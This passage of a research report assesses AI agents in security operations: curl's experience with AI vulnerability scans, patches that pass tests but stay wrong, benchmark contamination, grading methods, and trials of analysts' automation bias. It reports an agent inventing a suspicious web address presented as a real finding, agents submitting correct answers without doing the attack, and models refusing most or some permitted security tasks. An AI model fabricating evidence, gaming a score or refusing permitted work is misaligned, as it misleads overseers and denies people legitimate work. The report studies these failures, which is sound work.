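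curl offers a rare glimpse of what such a scan misses. The next release, in June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for the project, and the Mythos scan accounts for only one of them. The maintainers may already have known about a few of the rest when the scan ran. However, the scan reported no flaws in how curl handles memory, and the release fixed at least one, in which Stenberg lists curl as releasing the same piece of memory twice. One clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a program has no vulnerabilities.

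In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service for open-source projects, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. The maintainers assessed all of them, and Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the result:

| Maintainers' verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability (all of low severity) | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| The reverse of the truth | 1 |

The maintainers accepted 11% of the 45 findings as vulnerabilities, while the security firms confirmed 94% of those they reviewed. But 41 of the 45 (91%) identified a real problem, so the firms and the maintainers may be seeing findings of similar quality and judging them by different criteria. The maintainers had also recently raised their standard for what counts as a vulnerability, so they would have accepted more of the 45 a year earlier.

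Reports with no real problem behind them have become much rarer. They made up 66% of all reports up to the start of 2024. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of reports described an ordinary bug and some 15% a vulnerability, which leaves about 42% with neither. In the scanner's email, 9% were neither. The ability to tell a vulnerability from a bug has improved far less over this period, though Stenberg points out that human reporters are bad at this too.

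More accurate reports have meant more work for the maintainers, because a true report needs an assessment, a fix, a search for when the bug first appeared, and often a public notice, while a false one only has to be disproved. Stenberg says each report takes hours to days. By mid-2026, curl was getting more than one report a day, and for several days in October it got about ten a day, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of 24 October 2026. The team then decided to handle low- and medium-severity reports in public so that others could help.

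Users did benefit from this work. Stenberg counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, nearly as many as the reward programme had produced in almost seven years. Most were minor, but one was serious enough for curl to bring forward its October release. Many of the bugs that AI finds have never caused a user problems, and Stenberg says that curl may leave the scanner programme if it keeps sending trivial findings.

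### How a patch can pass the tests and still be wrong

Running a proof of concept confirms a flaw more reliably than it confirms a patch. A single success shows that the bug exists, but the bug may remain after patching even if one attempt to trigger it fails.

The program that crashes on long user names stores each name in a space of 64 characters and never checks the length. The agent's proof of concept sends a name of 200 characters. Each of the following patches would stop that crash and could pass the program's existing tests.

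| Patch | What is still wrong |
|---|---|
| Reject names of 200 characters or more | A name of 100 characters still overflows the space |
| Check the length on the login page | The same code still overflows when a name arrives from the password-reset page |
| Reject names longer than 20 characters | Customers with longer names can no longer log in |
| Cut every name to 64 characters | Two long names with the same beginning now belong to one user, who may see the other's data |

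The first two patches leave the vulnerability in place. The third causes a regression, which the tests will miss if none of them uses a long name. The fourth removes one vulnerability and may add another.

A tester can catch the first patch by trying names of many lengths, and the second by finding every route to the faulty code. The other two are harder to catch because the tester has to know what the program is supposed to do. Agents also tended to leave out such checks when they planned repairs to compromised machines.

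The clearest rates come from the AI Cyber Challenge, where the teams together patched 80% of the planted flaws they had found, and the Trail of Bits system patched 68% of those it had found. These are shares of flaws, so they don't measure how many wrong patches the teams submitted. Anthropic reports that customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, but doesn't report how many of the patches needed changes or caused regressions.

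Stenberg of curl wrote in May 2026 that AI tools can often offer a patch, but that it usually isn't a complete fix. He reported that some of the patches proposed in the November scan were almost exactly right, but that more often a maintainer had to work through the long report and write the fix. Two weeks after the email arrived, eleven of the bugs had still not been dealt with.

curl runs about 200 automated checks on every proposed change, and in January Stenberg expected these to filter out bad AI-written code before it took up anyone's time. By October, AI-assisted changes had become much more common and their quality was uneven. He suspected that some contributors did not understand the code their agents had written. curl now lets each contributor have only two proposed changes open at once, whether or not they use AI.

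The checks can't replace a reviewer. One of the scanner's 45 findings described curl's correct behaviour as a flaw and recommended an inferior method that would have introduced the vulnerability the report warned about. A proof of concept doesn't protect against this kind of mistake, because an agent that is wrong about what the program should do can demonstrate the correct behaviour, call it a vulnerability, and then show that its patch stops that behaviour.

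## How far can the test scores be trusted?

The published scores are good evidence of how agents fail, but weaker evidence of how often they would fail in a particular SOC. Some scores are probably too high, since three models earned at least half the points in a log investigation test without seeing any logs. Others are probably too low, since a written routine tripled a model's score for planning repairs on one compromised machine.

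### Answers the model may already know

Contamination means that a model's training data contained a test's questions or answers. The best models scored above 90% on BOTS v1, the 31-question Splunk competition, but contamination is an obvious risk because Splunk published the competition in 2017. Kassianik and colleagues filtered published solutions out of the agents' web searches, but they could not remove what the models had learned in training.

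They therefore asked six models the same questions without Splunk, the web or any other tool. In one version, each model received only the question. In the other, it also received the official answers to earlier questions, as the full agents had.

| Model | No tools, question only | No tools, earlier answers supplied | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.0% | 74.8% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.4% | 39.3% | 92.1% |
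| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.5% | 77.2% | 91.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14.6% | 19.9% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.1% | 18.9% | 83.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.9% | 62.1% | 81.0% |

(These are shares of the competition's 10,300 points, not of the questions.)

The models were given the earlier answers both with and without access to the logs and tools. That access added 14 points to Sol's score and 19 to Opus 4.8's, but 68 to Fable 5's. Sol's 91% is therefore weak evidence that it can investigate, much weaker than Fable 5's slightly lower score. The ranking by total score does not show this difference.

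Subtracting the no-tools score from the score with tools would overcorrect, because a model that memorized an answer might also have been able to find it in the logs. A low no-tools score doesn't rule out contamination, since a model may decline to answer without evidence even if the solution was in its training data. Kassianik and colleagues say that the results are consistent with contamination but don't show how the models got the answers, and each no-tools score comes from a single run.

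They recommend that any public SOC test include a check of this kind, reworded questions, private questions or recent incidents. Tests of attacking skill provide similar evidence. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which agents solved 14.4% of reused challenges but only 6.3% of those in live competitions, although the live ones may also have been harder.

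Contamination is probably a smaller problem for ALERT-BENCH, the triage test. It uses a public recording, but to benefit from that, a model would have to have memorized which individual log entries belong to the attack. SecRespond, the test on ten compromised machines, is now also public, so future models may be trained on it.

### Tidier than a real SOC

The no-tools results also show that a guided investigation helps models by giving them the answers to earlier questions, which an analyst facing a new intrusion would not have. Those answers raised Sol's score by 27 points, Opus 4.8's by 25 and Terra's by 21, even though the models still saw no logs.

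The mix of cases in a test can also mislead. Most cases in SIR-Bench, the AWS test, are attacks, partly because Begimher and colleagues took incidents that had been false alarms and carried out real attacks in the same environments. As a result, about 84% of their agent's escalations in the test were real attacks. That share would be far lower in an ordinary SOC.

Begimher and colleagues say that the share of false alarms among their AWS cases, 40%, is close to what a SOC sees in production. But in the Illinois SOC, 0.01% of network alerts came from successful attacks. The figures may describe different stages of the work, since the AWS cases come from an incident-response team's records, and such a team presumably sees few raw alerts.

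A test with few harmless alerts also can't measure a low false-alarm rate precisely. In ALERT-BENCH, the best of the five common designs wrongly escalated one of 1,022 harmless alerts. The 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 0.02% to 0.55%, or 2 to 55 false escalations in a day with 10,000 alerts. This range assumes a mix of harmless activity similar to the test's, where three detection rules produced 96% of the harmless alerts.

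Replayed logs leave out information that analysts have. Tsegai and colleagues point out that some alerts stay ambiguous until the agent knows an account's role or whether somebody approved the activity. An analyst could look up the change record or phone the account's owner, but the agents in ALERT-BENCH could do neither. In this respect, the test may underestimate how well agents would perform in a SOC that gave them such records.

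### An earlier critique, and whether it still applies

SentinelLABS's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* examines Microsoft's ExCyTIn-Bench, Meta's CyberSOCEval and CyberSecEval 3, and the Rochester Institute of Technology's CTIBench. It concludes that none of the four tests measures what matters to defenders. SentinelLABS objects mainly that the tests consist of separate, ready-made questions. Analysts instead work through a queue of alerts, and much of their skill lies in deciding what to look at and when to ask for help. None of the tests measures how long it takes to detect, contain or repair an intrusion.

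*CyberSOCEval* (2025), a paper with authors from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, turns malware logs and threat reports into multiple-choice questions with several correct options. According to SentinelLABS, models chose exactly the right options on about 43–53% of the threat-report questions and on fewer than 30% of the malware questions. Random guessing would get 1.7% and 0.63% respectively. The models plainly know something about the subject, but the scores don't show whether they could run an investigation.

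Newer tests address part of this criticism. Agents in ALERT-BENCH, SIR-Bench and SecRespond start from an alert or a compromised disk and decide for themselves what to examine.

Some newer studies also report the uncertainty in their scores, which SentinelLABS found missing from ExCyTIn-Bench. Begimher and colleagues ran their agent ten times and report standard deviations of one to three percentage points. The intervals that Kassianik and colleagues publish show that a test of 31 questions gives only a rough estimate of the gap between two models. On BOTS v1, Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by 12.8 points, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 27.4.

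None of these tests shows whether a SOC would stop attacks sooner. Canale comes closest by measuring time to containment and the number of alerts people had to review, but only in a simulation. Most tests also cover only one kind of environment, such as AWS logs in SIR-Bench.

SentinelLABS overstates one of its objections when it claims that all current benchmarks use language models to evaluate other language models. SentinelLABS itself reports that a fixed procedure scores the answers in CyberSOCEval, where a model only helped write the questions.

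### Who grades the report?

A program can check whether an agent escalated an alert, but an investigation ends in a written report, which researchers often grade with another language model. This judge can give credit for alert parroting, in which the agent only restates the alert. If the judge's reference answer includes a detail that was already in the alert, such as stolen credentials, a parroting report earns points for it. Comparing the report with the reference answer can't show whether the agent found the detail in the logs or copied it.

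Begimher and colleagues use a judge that assumes no attack took place unless the report provides concrete evidence beyond the alert.

At first, a language model matched individual findings with the engineers' list, but people often disagreed with its decisions, so ROUGE-L replaced it. ROUGE-L is a formula that finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. A score of 1 means the texts are identical, and anything above 0.42 counted as a match.

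The formula gives the same result every time, but it doesn't understand the text. If the expected finding is "The intruder copied files from the payroll bucket", the usual version of the formula gives these scores:

| Agent's statement | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The intruder copied no files from the payroll bucket | 0.94 | Match, although it states the opposite |
| Payroll data left the account through the stolen role | 0.24 | No match, although it means much the same |

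Such cases can't be very common, since the formula usually agreed with human reviewers. But Begimher and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best agreement with those reviewers, so agreement on new reports could be slightly lower. The engineers' lists of new findings overlapped by 81.3% on average, so the agent's score depends partly on who wrote the list.

In SecRespond, Wang and colleagues kept language models as judges but gave them less room for interpretation by having them grade each report against fixed checkpoints. The three judges came from different companies, and any two of them gave the same score on 72–75% of the checkpoints. They differed mainly in strictness, and GPT-5.4 Pro gave the lowest scores.

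All three judges were also among the 23 models tested, but none noticeably favoured models from its own company. The human expert who regraded a sample gave slightly higher scores than they did, which suggests that the judges did not inflate the scores. However, because the checkpoints are fixed, an agent gets no credit for finding a real problem that the experts left off the list.

In ALERT-BENCH, the agent escalates or dismisses the alert, and a program rather than a judge compares the decision with a label that the agent never sees. A well-written report therefore can't influence the score, but a lucky guess scores the same as a correct decision based on careful investigation. The labels can also be wrong, because any alert that doesn't match a recorded step of the attack is labelled harmless.

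In tests of attacking skill, an agent has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden text, but agents often give the correct answer without carrying out the attack. Milner and colleagues checked the transcripts and found that only 62–87% of correct answers, depending on the benchmark, followed a demonstrated attack. Counting only those answers lowered every model's score by 17–23%.

Hidden labels are probably the safest way to score a triage decision, but they can't be used to grade a report. For reports, the best-supported method is SecRespond's combination of fixed checkpoints, several judges and a human check.

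### Tests from companies with products to sell

Several of the main tests come from companies that gain from a particular result. AWS tested its own agent, and CrowdStrike and SuperIntel each compared general-purpose models with a specialised model of their own. Simbian sells SOC agents and publishes tests of other companies' models. Simbian's chief executive says in *Measuring LLM Performance in the SOC* that the company's leaderboard is "made possible by Simbian's AI SOC Agent". The leaderboard may therefore show which model works best in Simbian's product, and a different model might work best in another harness. SentinelLABS, which criticises other companies' tests, also belongs to a security vendor.

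A company can influence a result without falsifying anything, for example by choosing cases that suit its product or comparing it with a weak system. This doesn't always happen. In SecRespond, Alibaba's researchers tested several of the company's own Qwen models, and none came first. The commercial scanner that detected almost no persistence mechanisms in that test is also Alibaba's.

Independent replication would be the best protection. An outside team would need to run the same agent on the same cases to replicate the AWS result, but the paper doesn't provide enough for this. Begimher and colleagues don't name the model and had only announced plans to release the cases. BOTS v1 and SecRespond are easier to check because anyone can download the materials.

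Tsegai and colleagues, who work at two universities and Google, found that agents dismissed many real attacks. Canale, working alone, and the CrowdStrike researchers found the same tendency with other models and data. This agreement makes the tendency credible, but it doesn't confirm any particular miss rate. curl's maintainers, who have nothing to sell, checked the software flaws that Anthropic's scanner reported. They agreed that most of the problems were real but accepted few of them as vulnerabilities.

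### How much newer models improve the results

Many of the published failures come from models that their makers have since replaced. The best evidence on what has changed comes from SecRespond (Wang et al.), which tested older and newer models on the same machines with the same harness. The table shows the share of points each model missed.

| Older and newer model | Detection points missed | Planning points missed |
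|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 | 30.5% → 21.0% | 44.6% → 34.3% |
| GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 | 35.1% → 23.7% | 54.1% → 40.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro | 40.8% → 26.8% | 56.4% → 46.6% |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 39.3% → 29.3% | 66.8% → 64.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 | 37.9% → 34.2% | 49.3% → 57.0% |

(The Claude figures cover only the nine machines that Opus 4.7 agreed to investigate.)

In the first four pairs, about two-thirds to three-quarters of the detection failures and at least three-quarters of the planning failures remained. Kimi's planning got worse.

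Investigation tests show a somewhat larger improvement. Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed about 60% as many SIABENCH questions as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best score on ExCyTIn-Bench was 0.368 out of 1 in the version of the paper that SentinelLABS reviewed and 0.606 in the 2026 version. If the two versions are comparable, the gap to a perfect score also shrank to about 60% of its earlier size.

Less is known about triage. The miss rates of 40–70% in ALERT-BENCH come from five common designs, which Tsegai and colleagues ran only on GPT-4.1. They also ran their own design, AIDA, on five other models, using 300 alerts that included 54 attacks. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, caught 5 of the 54. The newer Qwen3.5 9B, which is about the same size, caught 50, as many as GPT-4.1 did with the same design. GPT-OSS 120B is more than ten times larger but caught only 33.

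A newer model might therefore do much better with the common designs as well, but assuming so would be risky because Claude Opus 4.6 also dismissed many real attacks in CrowdStrike's test.

### When a score is too low

Researchers often run every model in the same simple harness, so that differences in the results come from the models. This makes the comparison fair, but it can understate what a well-built product would do. Wang and colleagues gave some models a written routine from a working incident-response product. It tripled GPT-5.4's planning score on one machine and added 43 points on another. A product that includes such a routine could therefore do far better than the models did in the main SecRespond tests, although the routine did not help every model on every machine.

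Limits on a run can also lower a score. On BOTS v1, Kassianik and colleagues stopped any attempt after 250 messages. At the higher spending limit, this cut short 14 of DeepSeek v4 Flash's 93 attempts, and some of those 14 might otherwise have succeeded.

A low score can reflect the provider's rules more than the model's ability. Kassianik and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Sol on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The model refused about 91% of the attempts and solved 9.4% of the challenges. Thirteen days later, after their account had passed an OpenAI verification check, the same model solved 87.2%. Other conditions may have changed between the two runs, but the first score is clearly a poor measure of what the model could do.

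## What happens in live use, and do analysts catch the errors?

Analysts work faster with AI in most studies, and their accuracy usually improves. But they often fail to notice when an agent wrongly clears an attack. In one Microsoft trial, analysts who saw an agent label a phishing email harmless missed 46% of those attacks, compared with 17% for analysts without the agent. None of the studies of live use measures how many attacks a SOC misses once it relies on an agent.

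### Randomised trials

In a randomised trial, chance decides who works with the AI, so a clear difference between the groups is probably due to the AI. This is the strongest kind of evidence available, although most of it comes from Microsoft testing its own products.

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested an agent that judges emails that employees have reported as possible phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or opening malicious files). In the trial, 167 analysts from outside Microsoft each judged 25 emails. One group worked without the agent. A second group saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it had called malicious at the front of the queue. A third group got the emails in the same order but didn't know that an agent had produced it.

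Bono reports that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, but this figure is calculated, and no one reached that speed in the trial. The calculation assumes that the agent closes every email it judges harmless and that analysts read only the rest, which is how Microsoft's product works. It also assumes that the agent is always right, as it was on the 93 emails in the sample. Only 11 of those were malicious, so its true recall could be as low as about 72% despite the perfect score. On larger samples, Microsoft measured the agent's precision and recall at about 80%. At that accuracy, the gain falls to about 5 times, or 3 times if a fifth of the emails are malicious.

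Roughly four-fifths of the gain comes from emails that analysts no longer read. When they worked through the whole queue, those with the agent took about 50 minutes and those without it about 57, a difference that could be chance. (The paper labels these times as seconds per email, but its other figures fit only if they are minutes for the whole queue.)

Without the agent, analysts caught 79% of the malicious emails, and only 42% of the emails they flagged were malicious. With an agent that is 80% accurate and closes the harmless-looking emails itself, 88% of flagged emails are malicious. The share of malicious emails caught falls to 70%, but this drop is not statistically significant. An agent with realistic accuracy therefore spares analysts many false alarms, but the trial gives no evidence that it helps them catch more attacks.

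Two other Microsoft trials tested administrators instead of SOC analysts. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025) gave 162 freelance administrators four tasks on the rules that decide who may log in to a company's systems. Those with the agent scored 48% higher and, at the same accuracy, worked 43% faster. On the hardest task, finding missing rules, they averaged 0.46 out of 1, compared with 0.15 for those without the agent, so their answers were far from complete. The researchers did not measure whether anyone relied on the agent too much. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024), an AI assistant made administrators 34.5% more accurate and cut their time by 29.8%.

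The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reports even larger time savings for SOC analysts. Its *Beyond the Hype* (2025) compares analysts with and without an investigation product sold by Dropzone AI. In simulated scenarios, analysts with the product finished 45–61% faster and were 22–29% more accurate. The Alliance's summary doesn't include the number of participants or whether they were randomly assigned, so this comparison is harder to assess than Microsoft's trials.

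### Live operations

The best evidence on speed in live work comes from Bono, Grana and Xu (2024), in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*. They matched 89 organisations that had adopted Microsoft's Security Copilot with 88 similar organisations that had not, then compared how the time to resolve an incident changed in each group. Security Copilot is an assistant that summarises incidents, explains suspicious scripts and writes log searches. The data cover 95,522 incidents between March and August 2024.

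From the third month after adoption, the adopters' resolution times were 30% lower relative to the other group. Times did not improve in the first month, and the 13% improvement in the second could be due to chance. The third-month result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

The comparison also can't show that Copilot caused the improvement. Bono, Grana and Xu acknowledge that an organisation may have received a larger budget and hired more analysts at the same time as it bought Copilot. Organisations that expect the greatest benefit are also the most likely to buy it.

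More importantly, the researchers did not measure whether analysts reached the right conclusions. Quickly closing a real attack as a false alarm lowers the average resolution time just as a quick correct decision does.

The clearest evidence of how analysts use a language model when nobody prescribes a task comes from a study by Singh and colleagues. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that they examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts in one organisation sent to GPT-4 over ten months. About 31% of the queries concerned understanding or writing commands, and 22% concerned writing or editing text. Analysts rarely asked the model to decide anything for them, so the study provides little evidence about how people treat an agent that starts by giving a verdict.

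### An agent on a university's live tickets

The researchers who built a tier-1 agent inside a university SOC, described at the start of this report, have published two tests of it. The first is Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, a paper from a workshop at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. Two of the researchers processed eight real tickets, once by hand and once with the agent. (A ticket is the record in which analysts document an alert.)

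The researchers report an average time saving of about 40%, but the total time fell by 36%, from 105 to 68 minutes. They did each ticket twice, once by hand and once with the agent, and the order had a large effect. The agent saved 56% of the time on the four tickets they had already done by hand, but only 4% on the four they did with the agent first. On the second attempt, they already knew the answer. Alternating the order makes the total a fairer estimate than the result from either group, but the test covered only eight tickets, and the people being timed had built the tool.

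One of these tickets shows how a reviewer can help. The alert warned of an attack on a web server's database through a function called REVERSE. The agent judged the activity malicious and recommended isolating the server. When the researcher told it to check the actual traffic, the agent found a request for an ordinary image with "Reverse" in its file name and changed its verdict.

In the second test, which Banstola and colleagues published in September 2026, six of the SOC's more experienced analysts used the agent voluntarily on 108 live tickets over about three months. The analysts reused some or all of the agent's text in 91% of their final reports, but kept its verdict in only 67%. The table compares the verdicts. (Some of the counts follow from the published totals.)

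| Agent's verdict | Analyst closed as benign | Analyst left uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38 tickets) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40 tickets) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30 tickets) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

The analysts did not approve everything. They changed 36 verdicts, making 34 less serious and 2 more serious, but never overturned a benign one. These changes may all have been correct, since most alerts in a SOC are harmless. But the result would look the same if the agent had dismissed an attack and nobody had noticed. Banstola and colleagues did not have independent analysts recheck the tickets, so we can't tell whether this happened.

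The analysts drew on local knowledge for many of the changes. Fifteen of the uncertain tickets concerned a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. Its use can be a sign of an attack, but the analysts knew that students at the university often use it. The researchers attributed one of the seven outright disagreements to a clear mistake by the agent, which had treated a malware sample cited in the alert as something found on the computer. They considered the other six matters of judgement.

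The agent also invented a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. The address fitted the pattern the alert described, and nothing in the report distinguished it from a real finding. An analyst discovered the error by asking where the address came from. Analysts seldom asked such questions. On 91 of the 108 tickets, the analyst sent no message after starting the investigation.

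The time savings in this test are uncertain because nobody had timed the analysts' manual work. One analyst took a median of 7.6 minutes per ticket with the agent, and had estimated 15 minutes for doing the work by hand. Another took 20.6 minutes, and had estimated 8 for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one. Banstola and colleagues put the overall saving at 30–50%, based partly on the analysts' own accounts. The measured times include interruptions, which make the agent look slower than it was. But the analysts chose which tickets to give it and may have picked those that suited it.

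### How many planted errors analysts accepted

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's judgement without checking it, even when other evidence contradicts it. To measure it, researchers need to know when the machine is wrong. They rarely know this in field studies, but in an experiment they can insert the errors themselves.

The agent made no mistakes on the sample in Bono's phishing trial, so Bono created some by reversing its verdict on selected emails. For example, he labelled a fake Microsoft 365 message as harmless and attached the explanation the agent had written for a genuine one. Each analyst's queue contained one attack labelled harmless and one harmless email labelled malicious. Bono also told the analysts that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its harmless verdicts were correct.

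| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw it and agreed | Analysts without the agent who reached the same verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, correct | 86% | 65% |
| Malicious, wrong (planted) | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, wrong (planted) | 46% | 17% |

A wrong "harmless" verdict nearly tripled the rate at which analysts missed the attack. Each analyst saw only one such email, so the estimate is rough, but even the low end of the likely range is an increase of about 12 percentage points.

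Part of the increase may come from the order of the emails. Analysts with the agent always saw the wrongly cleared attack in the later part of the queue, surrounded by harmless messages, whereas analysts without the agent saw the emails in random order. A third group, which had the agent's order but not its verdicts, could have separated the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but Bono doesn't publish that group's miss rate on these emails.

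Bono concludes that analysts do not simply approve the agent's malicious verdicts, and they did spend about 50% longer on malicious emails than the control group. But the evidence on wrong malicious verdicts is weak, because the difference between 54% and 48% is not statistically significant. With so few analysts, the true effect could range from a modest decrease to an increase of about 25 points.

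He also argues that there is little benefit in having people review emails the agent considers harmless, because they usually agree with it. Yet the analysts caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had supposedly cleared. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, of which 120 are malicious, and the agent has a precision and recall of 80%. It would miss 24 attacks, and at the trial's rates, analysts reviewing the emails it had cleared would catch about 13 of them. The review would take roughly 26 hours, or two hours per attack caught, and would wrongly flag about 120 harmless messages. That may be too much time to spend on ordinary spam-like phishing, but worthwhile if one of the emails could lead to a ransomware attack.

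This seems to be the only published experiment to plant wrong verdicts from a security agent and count how many professional analysts accepted them. It covers emails, which an analyst can judge in about two minutes. A wrong verdict on a complex intrusion may be harder to catch because checking it means repeating much of the investigation.

Research in other fields supports this finding, though the size of the effect varies. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts used AI to help estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. They abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. This figure understates how often wrong advice changed a correct judgement, because the 560 assessments include cases where the advice was right.

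Expertise may offer some protection against automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. The evidence for it was much weaker where experts did tasks from their own work than where paid online participants judged matters they knew little about. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US Military Academy at West Point were less likely than the general public to follow wrong AI advice in an identification task. Bono's participants described themselves as security analysts and were doing a normal task for the job, so a lack of knowledge or interest is a less likely explanation for their 46% miss rate. However, 44 of the 167 had less than a year's experience.

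### Why review weakens when the agent is usually right

Accepting a reliable agent's verdict is often sensible for the individual analyst. In Bono's trial, the agent labelled 20 emails in each queue harmless, and 19 of those labels were correct, so an analyst who accepted all 20 would have been right 95% of the time. By the published rates, analysts who saw the verdicts and judged for themselves were right about 84% of the time, and those without the agent about 66%.

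Even the trial's scoring favoured accepting every label over reviewing them. Analysts earned four points for correctly identifying an attack and one for correctly identifying a harmless email. Accepting all 20 labels would have earned 19 points, while the analysts who reviewed them averaged about 18.5. Review would score higher only if catching an attack were worth more than about five times as much as recognising a harmless email. In a SOC it is usually worth far more than that, but an analyst whose manager counts closed tickets may have little reason to review the labels.

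As agents improve, reviewers also find fewer errors. In the earlier example of 10,000 alerts a day, someone who rechecked a hundred dismissals a day would find a mistake only about once every three months. Every other check would confirm that the agent was right, making further checks seem less necessary.

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations, including analysts, engineers and managers. In almost all the interviews, participants gave over-reliance the highest risk rating. One SOC manager said that people start to trust a model because it works, skip a review because that is easier, and then skip it again. Eventually, he said, the model makes more of the decisions "and we are not even noticing it." A few participants admitted that they did not always check a model's output.

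The participants named other causes. Tired or busy analysts take shortcuts, and junior analysts trust suggestions more than senior ones do. A model can make a wrong answer more convincing by giving a coherent explanation for it. People also feel less responsible for a decision they share with a machine.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and also when they viewed AI more favourably. In a SOC, approving the dismissal of an alert usually takes one click, while disagreeing means investigating the alert and writing up the result.

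How quickly vigilance declines is less certain. Bono's analysts were using the agent for the first time and worked for about an hour, so the 46% doesn't include any effect of habit. Towards the end of the university SOC study, one analyst reported no longer working tickets without the agent, which shows reliance but doesn't show that the analyst had become careless. To measure a decline, researchers would have to plant errors in the same analysts' work over several months.

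### What vendors' accuracy figures leave out

Microsoft has published unusually detailed figures for an agent in live use. Freitas and Gharib (2026), in *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot*, describe an agent that reexamines security incidents and raises a new alert when it finds malicious activity that existing alerts missed. Tens of thousands of organisations have the agent. Over 120 days, customers graded 1,088 of its alerts and judged 871 of them correct, a precision of 80.1%.

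The grades come from only 208 organisations, probably about 1% or less of those with the agent. Customers chose which alerts to grade, so the sample may not be typical. But the ten most active organisations supplied 23% of the graded alerts, so no handful of customers determines the result.

Automation bias could also inflate the figure, because a customer who believes a false alert will grade it as correct. About half the analysts in the phishing trial accepted a harmless email as malicious, whether or not they had seen the agent's verdict. The figure could also be too low. When Microsoft's staff reviewed the alerts that customers had rejected, they found some of the feedback ambiguous.

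Precision doesn't measure what the agent missed. The agent raised alerts in about 15% of the incidents it investigated, and Freitas and Gharib don't report how many of the other 85% contained undetected attacks. They estimated recall separately by removing known alerts from ten complex incidents and checking whether the agent could rediscover the activity. With GPT-5.4, it found 66% of what they had removed. The live precision figure comes from the older GPT-4.1, which did worse on this test, so the precision and recall figures are for different systems.

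Most vendors publish less than this. To check a claim such as Simbian's 95% accuracy, an outside evaluator would need several things:

- the number of alerts the agent received, including any that it refused or failed to finish
- a random sample of its decisions, with dismissals as well as escalations
- judgements on that sample from people who have not seen the agent's verdicts
- the share of real attacks in the sample, since precision depends on it
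- the versions of the model and harness that produced the results.

Missed attacks are so rare among dismissals that even a large random sample may contain none. To estimate recall, the evaluator could instead stage attacks on the live network and count how many the agent escalates. If it escalated 59 out of 59, its recall on attacks of that kind would be at least 95%, with 95% confidence. The result might not apply to real attackers, who may use methods the evaluator did not think of.

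An agent should also sometimes be compared with no investigation at all, rather than with a careful analyst. According to Freitas and Gharib, an organisation can see up to 232 incidents a day, and 51% are never resolved. An agent that misses a third of the attacks in those incidents is still an improvement if nobody would otherwise have looked at them. But it becomes dangerous if the SOC uses its verdicts to stop looking at incidents that people used to investigate.

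### How many security teams use agents

Surveys are the weakest evidence on reliability, but they show roughly how many people now face these problems. *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports on a survey that the threat-intelligence company Flashpoint published on 13 October.

| Use of AI agents for defence | Share of security teams |
|---|---|
| Using them actively | 25% |
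| Running a closed pilot | 20% |
| Considering them within 12–24 months | 35% |
| No plans | 20% |

Teams that use or are testing agents have them retrieve information and prioritise alerts, and some also let them block network addresses. Many remain wary of giving them that much authority, and one respondent said that a confidently wrong agent is worse than a slow one.

Flashpoint's 25% is much lower than the 70% in Illumio's survey who had given AI more freedom to act, but Illumio's survey was not limited to agents in cyber defence. Palmer doesn't say how many people Flashpoint surveyed, so the 25% is best read as a rough estimate.

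Concern about errors may not hold back adoption for long. Many of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted to use language models despite their doubts, because they felt that competitors and attackers left them little choice.

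## Why does the same agent behave differently from run to run?

The same agent can reach different verdicts on the same alert because the model picks its words partly at random and small numerical differences on the provider's servers change some of those picks. The instructions, the tool results or the model may also have changed. One different word early in an investigation can lead to a different search, different evidence and a different verdict. In the most detailed test on a security task, ten identical scans of one program together reported 243 different possible flaws, and only 56 appeared in every scan.

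### Chance in the choice of words

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software that runs the model chooses one. A setting called temperature controls how random that choice is.

Suppose a model writing its verdict on an alert gives "benign" a probability of 70% and "malicious" 30%. At a temperature of 1.0, it will write "malicious" in about three runs out of ten. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so every run should end in "benign".

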